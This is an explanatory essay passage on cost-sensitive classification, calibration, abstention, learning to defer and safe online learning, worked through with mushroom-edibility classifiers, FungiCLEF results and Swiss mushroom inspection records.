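Scores were lower the next year, on a different test set. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) reports a best average cost of 0.072, compared with 0.651 for the organisers' simple baseline model. The team with the best score, upupup, trained its model with a loss based on the expected cost of confusing poisonous and edible species. The overall winner, IES, scored 0.081. It used a re-ranking step that rules out edible species when there is a significant chance of poison, which is effectively a threshold on *p*.

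Such steps seem to matter more than skill at naming species. IES and another team, chirmy, named the wrong species about equally often (27.6% and 26.9% of the time), but chirmy's penalty was 0.396, nearly five times as high. DS@GT also trained its model to recognise poisonous species, but its penalty was 1.604. A system that named a poisonous species every time would have scored 1 at worst. The team had technical trouble with its submission, and its later entries did much better.

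A single cost score also does not show how often a classifier labels poisonous mushrooms edible, which is the number a forager most needs. The competition's ImageCLEF pages define the score as an average over observations. For 10,000 observations, a score of 0.072 could come from about seven false-edible errors and no other mistakes, or from 720 needless rejections and no false-edible errors.

The penalty of 100 is only a convention. In its task description for entrants, *FungiCLEF 2023*, ImageCLEF asked for models that minimise "the danger to human life", but under these penalties, correctly clearing 101 mushrooms outweighs one poisoning. FungiTastic, a larger collection that grew out of the same Danish records, keeps the 100-to-1 penalties for its own test. According to FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page, users may also set their own.

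### A threshold near one in a million

If a mushroom dinner is worth $15, a poisoning counts as a $1,500 loss under the FungiCLEF costs, which is far less than the price of a liver transplant. A forager who ate 100 mushrooms exactly at the threshold, each with a 1/101 chance of being poisonous, would have a 63% chance of at least one poisoning.

Governments weigh deaths against money using an official figure, the *value of a statistical life*. Economists derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 when deciding whether a safety measure was worth its cost. The figure suits a forager's decision quite well, since the forager is also deciding about a small risk.

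With *B* = $15 and *C* = $13.2 million, the threshold is 15/13,200,015, or about one in 880,000.

This assumes that every poisoning kills. Between 10% and 20% of amatoxin patients die even with medical care, so if deaths were the only harm, the expected cost of eating a death cap would be $1.3 million to $2.6 million. The threshold would then lie between one in 88,000 and one in 176,000. Counting transplants, hospital stays and suffering would lower it back towards one in a million. Someone who loves wild mushrooms might value the meal at $150, which would raise the threshold tenfold. But these thresholds are all between 90 and 9,000 times stricter than FungiCLEF's.

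### What if death has an infinite cost?

Some people will object to assigning a finite loss to a death. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook on neural networks, by making the loss from a fatal meal infinite. In their example, a classifier is given a photograph of a death cap and outputs a probability of only 0.2 that the mushroom is one. Eating the mushroom has an expected loss of 0.2 × ∞ + 0.8 × 0 = ∞. Discarding it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so discarding it is the better choice.

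The advice is right, but it doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. Any loss greater than four meals gives the same answer, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

Assigning an infinite loss to death also makes the rule forbid too much. If the probability that the mushroom is poisonous were one in a billion instead of 0.2, the expected loss from eating it would still be infinite. No classifier can justify a probability of exactly zero, so the rule forbids eating any wild mushroom, whatever the classifier computes. It also forbids eating shop mushrooms and driving to the shop, since each carries some risk of death. When every option has an infinite expected loss, the rule can't rank them.

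A large but finite cost avoids these problems. It also fits how people behave, because anyone who drives to a wood to look for mushrooms accepts a very small risk of death for a modest pleasure. It is harder to defend when many people use the same threshold. If users ate a million mushrooms, each with exactly a one in 880,000 chance of being poisonous, about one would be poisonous, and by this calculation $15 million worth of dinners would be fair compensation. Many people would reject that, especially if the app's owner made money from it and a user died. But any threshold above zero permits some deaths among enough users, so the objection is really about who gets to choose the cost.

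With a finite cost, the threshold also stays the same when four people share the dish, because the value of the meal and the cost of a poisoning both quadruple. Anyone who thinks losing a whole family is worse than four separate deaths would have to raise *C* for shared meals.

Instead of putting a price on a poisoning, a developer can set a *maximum tolerated risk*, such as one in a million per mushroom, and have the classifier call nothing above it edible. The limit still implies a price. Someone who gives up a $15 meal when the risk is above one in a million, but eats it when the risk is below, is acting as if a poisoning cost $15 million. A fixed limit also doesn't account for how much the mushroom is worth, so a starving hiker and a cook who wants a garnish get the same answer. The developer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each mushroom or to a longer period, because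 small risks add up. A forager who eats 200 mushrooms a year, each at a risk of one in a million, runs a risk of about one in 5,000 over the year.

Giving safety *strict priority* also leaves the forager with nothing to eat from the wood. Under this rule, the forager compares options by their risk of poisoning alone and considers the meal only to break ties. Unlike assigning an infinite loss to poisoning, this lets the forager choose the safer of two risky dinners. But throwing a mushroom away carries no risk of poisoning, so it is always the preferred option. The obvious fix is to treat all risks below some level as zero, which turns strict priority into a maximum tolerated risk.

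A finite cost and a maximum tolerated risk both pass these tests, and for a single mushroom both set a threshold on *p*. The finite cost seems better for a forager who decides only for herself, because she knows what the meal is worth to her. An app's developer doesn't know who will eat the mushroom or why, so a maximum tolerated risk is probably better for an app.

### Probabilities too small to check

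Either way, the threshold helps only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate at that level. A classifier is well *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among mushrooms to which such a classifier gives a 1% chance of being poisonous, about 1% are. A developer can check this by having experts identify mushrooms with the same predicted probability and counting the poisonous ones.

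A threshold of 1% is easy to check. If the developer tests 300 mushrooms that the classifier would call edible and none are poisonous, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such mushrooms are poisonous. If the rate were higher, 300 edible mushrooms in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. For a threshold of one in a million, the same test takes about three million mushrooms, none of them poisonous.

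No existing collection of mushroom observations is large enough to verify a predicted one-in-a-million chance of being poisonous. The FungiCLEF training data contain 177,170 observations. Even if a classifier gave each of them that chance and all were edible, the developer could conclude only that the true rate of poisonous mushrooms was below about one in 59,000.

The experts would also have to be almost perfect. If they mislabelled one mushroom in 10,000, the million mushrooms expected to include one poisonous specimen would have 100 wrong labels.

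A neural network can output a probability of 0.000001 because its output formula allows arbitrarily small numbers, but nobody has checked probabilities that small against real mushrooms. Methods that use labelled examples to prove an upper limit on a classifier's errors face the same shortage of data.

### Asking an expert

So far the classifier has had to choose between "edible" and "poisonous". It can also *abstain*, which means declining to answer and passing the mushroom to a person or a further test. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a form of this rule in which the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from abstaining.

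Suppose that a poisoning costs 100, a lost meal costs 1, and showing a mushroom to an expert costs 0.2 in time and travel. Suppose too that the expert is never wrong. The expected costs are then:

| Probability of poison | Answer "edible" | Answer "poisonous" | Ask the expert | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Edible |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Ask |
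| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Poisonous |

"Edible" has a lower expected loss than asking when 100 × *p* is less than 0.2, that is, when *p* is below 0.002. "Poisonous" has a lower expected loss than asking when 1 − *p* is less than 0.2, that is, when *p* is above 0.8. Between those two values the classifier should ask.

Without an expert, the threshold was 1/101, or about 0.0099. The expert now inspects mushrooms with probabilities between 0.002 and 0.0099, which the forager would have eaten, and those between 0.0099 and 0.8, which the forager would have thrown away even though many are edible.

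In general, the classifier should answer "edible" when the probability of poison is below *k*/*C* and "poisonous" when it is above 1 − *k*/*B*, where *k* is the penalty for asking. As *k* rises, the range in which the classifier asks shrinks from both ends. At *k* = 0.9, it would ask only when the probability is between 0.009 and 0.1. If *k* were above roughly 0.99, it would never ask, because at any probability either eating the mushroom or throwing it away would have a lower expected penalty.

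With a more realistic estimate of the harm from poisoning, the classifier should send almost every mushroom to an expert. If a poisoning is as bad as losing 880,000 meals, and asking an expert is still as bad as losing a fifth of a meal, the classifier should answer "edible" only when the chance of poison is below one in 4.4 million. Nobody could verify a probability that small. On this reasoning, a sensible mushroom app would give only two answers, "poisonous" and "ask an expert". It could still save people the trouble of taking obviously poisonous mushrooms to be inspected.

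Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and abstentions when the estimates are wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a group of mushrooms a 0.1% chance of being poisonous when the true figure is 1%. It will clear them at an expected loss of 1 each, when the loss from asking would have been 0.2. The paper proposes a separate abstention threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. For mushrooms, a developer could require much more certainty for "edible" than for "poisonous", and choose both thresholds by testing them on labelled examples.

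### Coverage and error

The share of cases that a system answers is its *coverage*. A system that never answers makes no errors but has zero coverage, so an error rate means little without the coverage. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the trade-off between error rate and coverage theoretically. It treats the system as two functions, one that gives an answer and one that decides whether to release it, and plots the error rate among released answers against coverage. It also analyses learners that refuse to answer whenever two rules consistent with the training data disagree about a case.

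Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method ranks a trained network's answers by confidence and withholds the least confident ones until the error rate falls to a level the user has chosen. They tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as wrong if the true category was not among the network's five best guesses. The method reduced the error rate to 2%, a limit they could guarantee with 99.9% probability, while the network still answered for almost 60% of the photographs. An error rate of 2% would still be far too high for mushrooms.

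The trade-off works only if the errors are among the less confident answers. Take again the invented app that cleared 884 mushrooms, two of them poisonous, and suppose that it now withholds its 300 least confident "edible" answers. There are three possibilities:

| Poisonous mushrooms among the 300 withheld | Poisonous mushrooms still cleared | Risk among cleared mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 584 | 0% |
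| 1 | 1 of 584 | 0.17% |
| 0 | 2 of 584 | 0.34% |

Before the change, the risk was 0.23%. If the app was confident that both poisonous mushrooms were edible, abstaining has made its "edible" answers less reliable on average. That can easily happen with a species missing from the training data. A classifier trained on the 1987 records, which don't include the death cap, can label a death cap edible with high confidence.

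### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. The researchers tested abstention on five image and text data sets in which a misleading clue, such as the background behind a bird, worked for most examples but failed for some groups. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy. But it often helped much more on groups where the classifier was already accurate, and for some groups the answers the classifier still gave became less accurate.

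Suppose an app classifies 900 mushrooms of common kinds and 100 of one rare poisonous kind. It misclassifies 18 of the common mushrooms, all with low confidence. It calls 40 of the rare ones edible with high confidence, because they resemble a common edible species, and calls the other 60 poisonous, mostly with low confidence. The developer then sets the app to abstain when its confidence is low. It abstains on 100 of the common mushrooms, including all 18 errors, and on 50 of the rare ones, all of which it had classified correctly.

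| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All mushrooms answered | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Common kinds | 98% | 100% |
| Rare poisonous kind | 60% | 20% |

Judged by the first row alone, the change is an improvement. Abstaining can't create a false-edible error, but it doesn't prevent any here either, since the app clears the same 40 poisonous mushrooms before and after the change. The danger is that users who see the higher accuracy and know that the app declines hard cases may put more trust in the answers it does give, which are mostly wrong for the rare kind.

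Jones and colleagues traced the effect to how confident a model is, within each group, when it is right and when it is wrong. They proved that, under certain assumptions, abstention tends to widen existing accuracy gaps. To counter this, they first narrowed the gaps by training models with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Accuracy was then similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining improved it for every group. This method again requires someone to identify the groups beforehand.

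### When the expert can also be wrong

The calculation with *k* = 0.2 assumed a perfect expert. Suppose instead that the expert wrongly passes 1% of the poisonous mushrooms people show them. The expected cost of asking is then 0.2 + 100 × 0.01 × *p*, or 0.2 + *p*. The lower threshold stays close to 0.002, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to 0.4. It is now better to throw away a mushroom with a 50% chance of being poisonous, because the expected cost is 0.5. Asking would cost 0.7, which is 0.2 for the consultation plus 0.5 for the chance that the expert is wrong.

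When a classifier should abstain depends on both the classifier and the person who takes over. Research on this problem is called *learning to defer*. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models that account for the later decision-maker's strengths and biases when choosing which cases to pass on. Such a model can keep a case that is hard for it if the person would probably do even worse, and pass on a fairly easy one if the person would do even better.

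These early systems learned about one expert and needed retraining if somebody else took over. The system in *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a small set of decisions by whichever expert is available to adjust which cases it passes on. This is closer to what an app would need, since mushroom inspectors change from day to day and village to village. It would still be hard to measure how often an inspector misses a deadly species, for the same reason that one-in-a-million probabilities are hard to check.

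### Mushroom inspection in Switzerland

Switzerland has long had the fallback that such a system needs. Foragers take their finds to an official inspection point, where a trained inspector removes anything poisonous, inedible or spoiled. In *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox* (July 2026), Tox Info Suisse, the national poisons centre, calls this the only safe way to have mushrooms identified. The inspector can handle, smell and cut open the mushroom, whereas a photo classifier has only a picture.

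The records from the canton of Basel-Stadt show how often inspectors find something dangerous. The figures come from Gass, in *Pilzkontrollen 2024 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt*, and from Schiess (2025), in *Pilzkontrollen 2025 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt*:

| Year | Inspections | With poisonous species | With deadly species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 788 | 31 | 12 |
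| 2023 | 175 | 40 | 0 |
| 2024 | 508 | 58 | 3 |
| 2025 | 473 | 57 | 2 |

Over the four years, 17 of 1,944 inspections found a deadly species, or about one in 114. Gass reports that in 2024 an inspector removed death caps that a family had picked. About 50 grams of them would be enough to kill an adult.

One in 114 is 0.87%, which is below the FungiCLEF threshold of 1/101, or 0.99%. A forager who applied that threshold to the whole basket, and worried only about deadly species, would eat every basket uninspected. If an inspector were available at a cost of 0.2, the same forager would have every basket inspected, because 0.87% is above the 0.2% threshold for inspection.

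Deadly mushrooms are a tiny part of what inspectors see. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (Brülhart, 2026) records 112.6 kilograms of mushrooms over 100 inspections in the villages of Wünnewil-Flamatt and Ueberstorf. Of that, 16 grams, or about one part in 7,000 by weight, was deadly. It was *Galerina marginata*, the funeral bell, which contains amatoxins. An inspector who checked only a sample of each basket would almost certainly have missed it.

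It is harder to tell how many lives the inspections save. Schiess credits the two inspections that found deadly species in 2025 with preventing severe poisonings. They probably did, but nobody knows whether the foragers would have eaten everything in their baskets. The records also don't include mushrooms that inspectors wrongly passed, and people who go to an inspection point may be more careful than other foragers, or less experienced. According to Swissinfo's *31 Kontrollstellen helfen gegen giftige Pilze* (2026), Tox Info Suisse counted 91 mushroom poisonings in 2024 from doctors' reports that it could evaluate. None was fatal, and only one, from a death cap, was severe. These figures are consistent with inspection working well, but there is no comparable group of Swiss foragers without access to it.

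### When no expert is available

The canton of Zurich has 31 mushroom inspection points in season. According to Swissinfo, they close from the first to the tenth of each month, when the canton bans picking. Service is more limited elsewhere. In 2026, the neighbouring villages of Frenkendorf and Füllinsdorf offer inspections by telephone appointment with one of two experts.

Some cantons have dropped the duty to provide inspection points. VAPKO, the association of official mushroom inspectors, is petitioning the Swiss parliament to restore it everywhere (*Sauver le contrôle des champignons*). According to the petition, inspectors also identify mushrooms for hospitals after a suspected poisoning, so a canton that closes its inspection points loses that help too. A VAPKO representative quoted by Swissinfo says demand is growing.

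Uncomfortably, Chow's rule has the forager take more risk when no expert is available. In the example with *C* = 100, the probability of poison below which the forager should eat rises from 0.002 back to 0.0099. If a mushroom has a 0.5% chance of being poisonous, the forager should show it to an expert if there is one, and otherwise eat it. The logic is sound for those costs, since without an expert the only alternative to eating is to waste a meal.

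A maximum tolerated risk avoids this. A limit of 0.002 stays the same whether or not an inspector is on duty, and every mushroom above it that nobody can inspect is thrown away. This wastes more edible mushrooms, which a forager can accept.

An app also has to make clear what its refusal means. "Unable to identify" leaves the decision to a hungry person who has already picked the mushrooms and may be inclined to think they are safe. If the app can't name an inspector who is available before the user plans to eat, it should tell the user not to eat the mushroom.

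## Can a system learn what is edible without a lethal mistake on the way?

The classifiers described so far learned from mushrooms that were already labelled. A program can also learn by trial and error, choosing an action and observing what follows. Researchers have used the 1987 mushroom records to test this kind of learning in a simulation, where a poisoning only lowers the program's score.

### Learning by eating

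Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned the records into a *bandit* task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". An *agent*, meaning a program that chooses actions, receives the features of one mushroom at a time and either eats it or leaves it. Leaving a mushroom earns 0 and eating an edible one earns 5. Eating a poisonous one costs 35 half the time and earns 5 otherwise, so its expected value is

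0.5 × (−35) + 0.5 × 5 = −15.

The agent never receives the labels and learns about a mushroom only by eating it. Even a harmless meal is weak evidence that the mushroom is edible, because half the poisonous meals also earn a reward of 5.

Each agent in the experiment used a neural network to estimate the reward for eating or leaving a mushroom with given features. After every mushroom, the program trained the network further on the agent's most recent results, up to 4,096 of them. Three agents took the action with the higher estimate, except that one of them acted at random 1% of the time and another 5%. The fourth used the paper's own method, which replaces each of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with a probability distribution. For each mushroom, this agent drew weights at random from the distributions and took the action with the higher estimated reward under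 those weights. Early on, the draws varied widely, so it ate some mushrooms and left others. As results came in, the distributions narrowed and its choices became more consistent.

The agent that never acted at random ate nothing for about the first 1,000 mushrooms, then suddenly began to eat. The agent with 5% random actions seemed to experiment too much. The fourth agent ate from the beginning and soon chose almost perfectly, but it learned to do so by eating poisonous mushrooms. It tried unfamiliar mushrooms because it was uncertain about them, whereas a forager should treat the same uncertainty as a reason not to eat.

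In their experiment, Blundell and colleagues measured total *regret*, which is how much less the agent earned than a player who knew every label would have. Leaving an edible mushroom adds 5 to the regret, and eating a poisonous one adds 15 on average, so a poisoning counts the same as leaving three edible mushrooms. An agent that knew the exact probabilities would eat any mushroom with less than a 25% chance of being poisonous.

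If the first 1,000 mushrooms were 51.8% edible, like the data set, the agent that ate none of them had a regret of about 2,590. It would have had the same regret if it had eaten all the edible ones and 173 poisonous ones. The agent that acts randomly 5% of the time keeps eating poisonous mushrooms even after its network has learned everything. Half of its random actions are meals and 48.2% of those are poisonous, so it is poisoned about 12 times per 1,000 mushrooms.

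None of this is a flaw in the experiment, which was designed to test exploration. But a higher penalty wouldn't make the agent safe, because the agent could still learn what is poisonous only by eating it.

### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

A cautious learner gets its labels from a teacher and does not guess. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) describe a learner that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call it *reliable* if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. It must also, with high probability, answer "I don't know" in only a small share of cases.

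The learner starts with a list of every rule that might be true. It crosses off each rule that conflicts with a labelled example, and answers a new case only if all the remaining rules give the same answer.

In a simplified example, mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features: white gills, a ring on the stem and a swollen base. Any of these may be a warning sign, and a mushroom is poisonous if it has at least one warning sign and edible otherwise. There are eight possible sets of warning signs, from none of the features to all three, and each set gives a different rule. An expert then labels two mushrooms.

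1. The first has a ring but neither of the other features, and it is edible. A ring can't be a warning sign, so the four rules that include it go. Four remain: no warning signs at all, white gills, a swollen base, or both of these.
2. The second has white gills and a swollen base but no ring, and it is poisonous. At least one of its two features must be a warning sign, so the rule with no warning signs goes and three remain.

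The three remaining rules classify the eight possible descriptions as follows:

| White gills | Ring | Swollen base | If gills are the sign | If the base is the sign | If both are signs | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | edible | edible | edible | Edible |
| no | yes | no | edible | edible | edible | Edible |
| yes | no | no | poisonous | edible | poisonous | Don't know |
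| yes | yes | no | poisonous | edible | poisonous | Don't know |
| no | no | yes | edible | poisonous | poisonous | Don't know |
| no | yes | yes | edible | poisonous | poisonous | Don't know |
| yes | no | yes | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | Poisonous |
| yes | yes | yes | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | Poisonous |

The learner refuses to classify four of the eight cases. Suppose the next mushroom has white gills and neither of the other features, and the expert finds that it is edible. The only rule left is that a swollen base is the sole warning sign, so the learner can now classify every case.

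If the true rule was among the original eight, none of these answers can be wrong. A correct label never conflicts with the true rule, so the learner never crosses that rule off, and any answer on which all the remaining rules agree is also the true rule's answer.

Later frameworks rest on the same argument but count refusals differently. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets cases arrive in any order, even the least favorable, and limits the total number of refusals. El-Yaniv and Wiener count refusals as lost coverage, where coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers. When the labels contain no errors and the true rule is among the candidate rules, a classifier can be right on every case it answers, but how many cases it can answer remains an open question.

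### When the true rule is not on the list

The fool's webcap (*Cortinarius orellanus*) is a deadly mushroom with rust-coloured gills, no true ring and no swollen base, which puts it in the first row of the table. All eight rules classify such a mushroom as edible, so the learner would have judged it safe before the expert labelled anything. The true rule would have to classify mushrooms with none of the three features as poisonous, and no rule on the list does.

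The learner would also keep making this false-edible error. In Li and colleagues' framework, it receives a label only when it refuses to classify a mushroom, and it never refuses a webcap. The labels it does receive can't show that the list of rules is wrong. It refuses only when some remaining rules predict "edible" and others "poisonous", so at least one rule will match whichever label it receives. To find the error, somebody would have to check mushrooms that the learner had classified without refusing.

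One remedy is to list more candidate rules. Three yes-or-no features give eight descriptions and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the list includes all 256, the learner no longer classifies the webcap as edible without a label. But it can't classify any other new description either, because half of the remaining rules will always classify it as edible and half as poisonous. It can only memorise the label for each description, which takes up to eight refusals here. Memorising is infeasible for the 1987 records, which have 1.4 quadrillion possible descriptions. A learner can classify a new kind of mushroom only if somebody has ruled out most of the possible rules beforehand, and that step may rule out the true one.

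Sometimes no list is long enough. The edible field mushroom has a ring, gills that are not white and no swollen base, and the same is true of the deadly funeral bell. With only these three features, the two have the same description, so every possible rule is wrong about one of them. Li and colleagues treat such a case like a biased coin. The learner refuses until it has seen enough labels to estimate the probability for that description, which takes up to

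(1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

refusals, where ε is the permitted error in the estimate and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Estimating the probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take 18,444 refusals for a single description. The forager would then have a probability, and would still need a threshold.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the requirement that the true rule be on the list. Under certain technical conditions, their learner does as well as the best rule on the list, and the region where it abstains shrinks as the sample grows. This guarantee does not rule out lethal mistakes, because if the best rule labels funeral bells edible, a learner that matches it will too. The exact method also requires too much computation, so in practice they approximate it.

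### How often must a cautious learner refuse?

Rivest and Sloan's learner needs enough examples to make disagreement rare. If there are *K* rules on the list, a sufficient number is

(*K*/ε) × (ln *K* + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is now the share of cases it may refuse and δ the chance that it refuses more. With that many examples, each surviving rule is probably wrong on at most ε/*K* of the cases, so all of them together disagree with the true rule on at most ε. For the eight rules above, about 4,060 labelled mushrooms are enough for 95% confidence that the learner will refuse at most 1% of later mushrooms from the same wood. This is a worst-case figure, and the example needed only three.

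Li and colleagues give a simpler limit. Every refusal brings a label that eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with n rules refuses at most n − 1 times, or seven times in the example. To show why a short list of rules helps, they describe a bar where one unknown patron starts fights and another unknown patron prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers but only 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that memorises groups may need 1,024 refusals, while one that eliminates pairs needs at most 89.

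In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider rules in which exactly one combination of features is positive. If that combination is the only poisonous one and there are 22 yes-or-no features, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to refuse to classify 4,194,303 mushrooms, since any new combination could be the deadly one. If it is allowed one mistake, it never has to refuse, because it can call every mushroom edible until someone eats a poisonous one.

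The same trade exists for any finite list of rules. Sayedi and colleagues' learner follows the majority of the remaining rules when the minority is small, and refuses when it is large. These are its limits for a list of one million rules:

| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |

A slight refinement reduces the 2,000 to about 1,414. This is an excellent trade-off for many tasks, but here one of the allowed mistakes could kill someone.

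The table counts both kinds of mistake alike, but a mushroom learner needs to avoid only one, calling a poisonous mushroom edible. Another of Sayedi and colleagues' methods happens never to make that mistake when the rules are lists of warning signs. It sorts features into known warning signs, known harmless features and undecided ones. It calls a mushroom with a known warning sign poisonous and one with only known harmless features edible. If a mushroom has no known warning sign but has one undecided feature, the learner declines to classify it. If two or more features are undecided, the learner calls it poisonous without being sure.

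With 22 features, this method throws away at most 11 edible mushrooms by mistake. If it makes *M* such mistakes, it refuses to answer at most 22 − 2*M* times. It never calls a poisonous mushroom edible, as long as the true rule is a list of warning signs. An expert would have to inspect the rejected mushrooms as well as the refused ones, so the learner can find out when it was wrong.

### A classifier that may only err towards caution

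Syed, Slivkins and Mishra (2010), in *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries*, built this asymmetry into their definition of a safe classifier. They studied how a search engine can detect changes in what people mean by a query. People who type "independence day" usually mean the American holiday, but when a film of that name came out, many of them suddenly meant the film. Missing such a shift could be very harmful, while a false alarm only led to some extra testing. They call a classifier *safe* if, given only correctly labelled examples, it never misses a shift.

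Applied to mushrooms, their classifier answers "edible" only if every rule on the list that classifies all the known edible mushrooms as edible also classifies the new one as edible. It calls any doubtful mushroom poisonous instead of answering "I don't know". The number of edible mushrooms it can reject before it has learned the rule depends on what they call the list's *diameter*, the length of the longest possible series of mushrooms in which each one could still be poisonous even if all the earlier ones were edible.

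The diameter varies greatly with the kind of rule. Suppose edible mushrooms fill a box, meaning that each measurement, such as cap diameter or stem height, lies within some normal range. The classifier keeps the smallest box that contains every known edible mushroom and accepts a new one only if it lies inside the box or within a fixed margin of it. The number of needless rejections grows in proportion to the number of measurements divided by the margin. If a flat boundary separates the two classes instead, the limit on needless rejections is (1 + 1/margin) raised to the power of the number of measurements. On a scale where every feature vector has length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a limit of 1,331 rejections for three measurements and about 7 × 10²⁰ for twenty.

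The margin is safe only if no poisonous mushroom lies just outside the edible range, an assumption that may fail for death caps that look like edible species. The classifier also depends completely on correct labels. If someone records even one death cap as edible, the box expands to include it and never shrinks back.

### Measuring toxicity instead of tasting

Laboratory tests can provide information that an expert can't get by looking. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that chooses which items to measure. Each measurement gives a noisy reading of the item's value and safety. The learner tries to find the most valuable item within a safety limit, using as few measurements as possible.

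The method skips measurements that no longer matter. The learner needn't measure the taste of a mushroom that is clearly toxic, or the exact toxicity of one that tastes clearly worse than another already shown to be safe. Good mushrooms close to the toxicity limit need the most measurements. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance from the limit, so a mushroom half as far from it takes about four times as many.

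At a confidence level the user chooses, the final pick is close to the best safe item and exceeds the safety limit by no more than a small tolerance. A developer can allow for the tolerance by setting the limit lower. But the guarantee covers only the final pick, and the program may sample items far over the limit while learning. That is harmless if a laboratory tests the items, but it can be fatal if someone eats them. The method also assumes that value and toxicity are weighted sums of an item's features, and it seems unlikely that a few weights could describe which mushrooms contain amatoxins.

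### Asking a mentor

Learning can also continue in the field if somebody competent is there to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that receives a case in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round. If each meal carries a one in 1,000 risk of death, a forager has an average payoff of 0.999 but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 meals.

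The usual standard in learning theory is only that average regret per round approaches zero. If the number of poisonings grows as the square root of the number of mushrooms, an agent suffers 100 poisonings in 10,000 mushrooms and 1,000 in a million. Its average falls from 1% to 0.1%, so by this standard it is learning well. Plaut and colleagues instead require that two quantities approach zero: the whole gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

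They first prove that no method can do both in general. Here is a numerical version of their argument. Suppose the range of a single measurement is divided into 25,000 sections, each with its own right answer that reveals nothing about the others. The agent faces a million mushrooms and asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 24,000 sections, and about half of its guesses will be wrong. If each wrong answer carries an average one-in-100,000 risk of death, almost half a million of them leave the agent with less than a 1% chance of survival, while the mentor survives for certain.

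The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that a program could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class may be infinite, but it can't be flexible enough to fit every pattern of answers. The second, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Formally, copying the mentor's action from another case changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two cases, where *L* is a constant the agent needn't know.

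The algorithm gives every candidate rule a weight. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of rules that predicted the wrong action. In other rounds, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights so that it makes few mistakes. Before acting, it looks for a similar case in which the mentor took the action the rule proposes, and asks for help if none is close enough, which limits the harm each mistake can do.

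The theorem's upper limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls slowly, roughly as *T* to the power of −1/(4*n* + 2) for *n* numerical features and *T* rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit after a million mushrooms is 37% with three features and 86% with 22. Lowering it to 10% would take 10¹⁴ mushrooms with three features and 10⁹⁰ with 22, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An actual agent might ask much less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

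The assumption of local generalisation also fits mushrooms poorly. Eating a death cap carries at least a 10% chance of death. If an edible species differs from it by only 0.01 on the feature scale, *L* must be at least 10, and the limit on the agent's extra risk grows in proportion to *L*. The assumption is more reasonable if the features include one that separates the two species well, such as the sac at the base of a death cap's stem.

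The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless inspector will be about as safe as that inspector. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a system at all without a mentor who is almost always safe.

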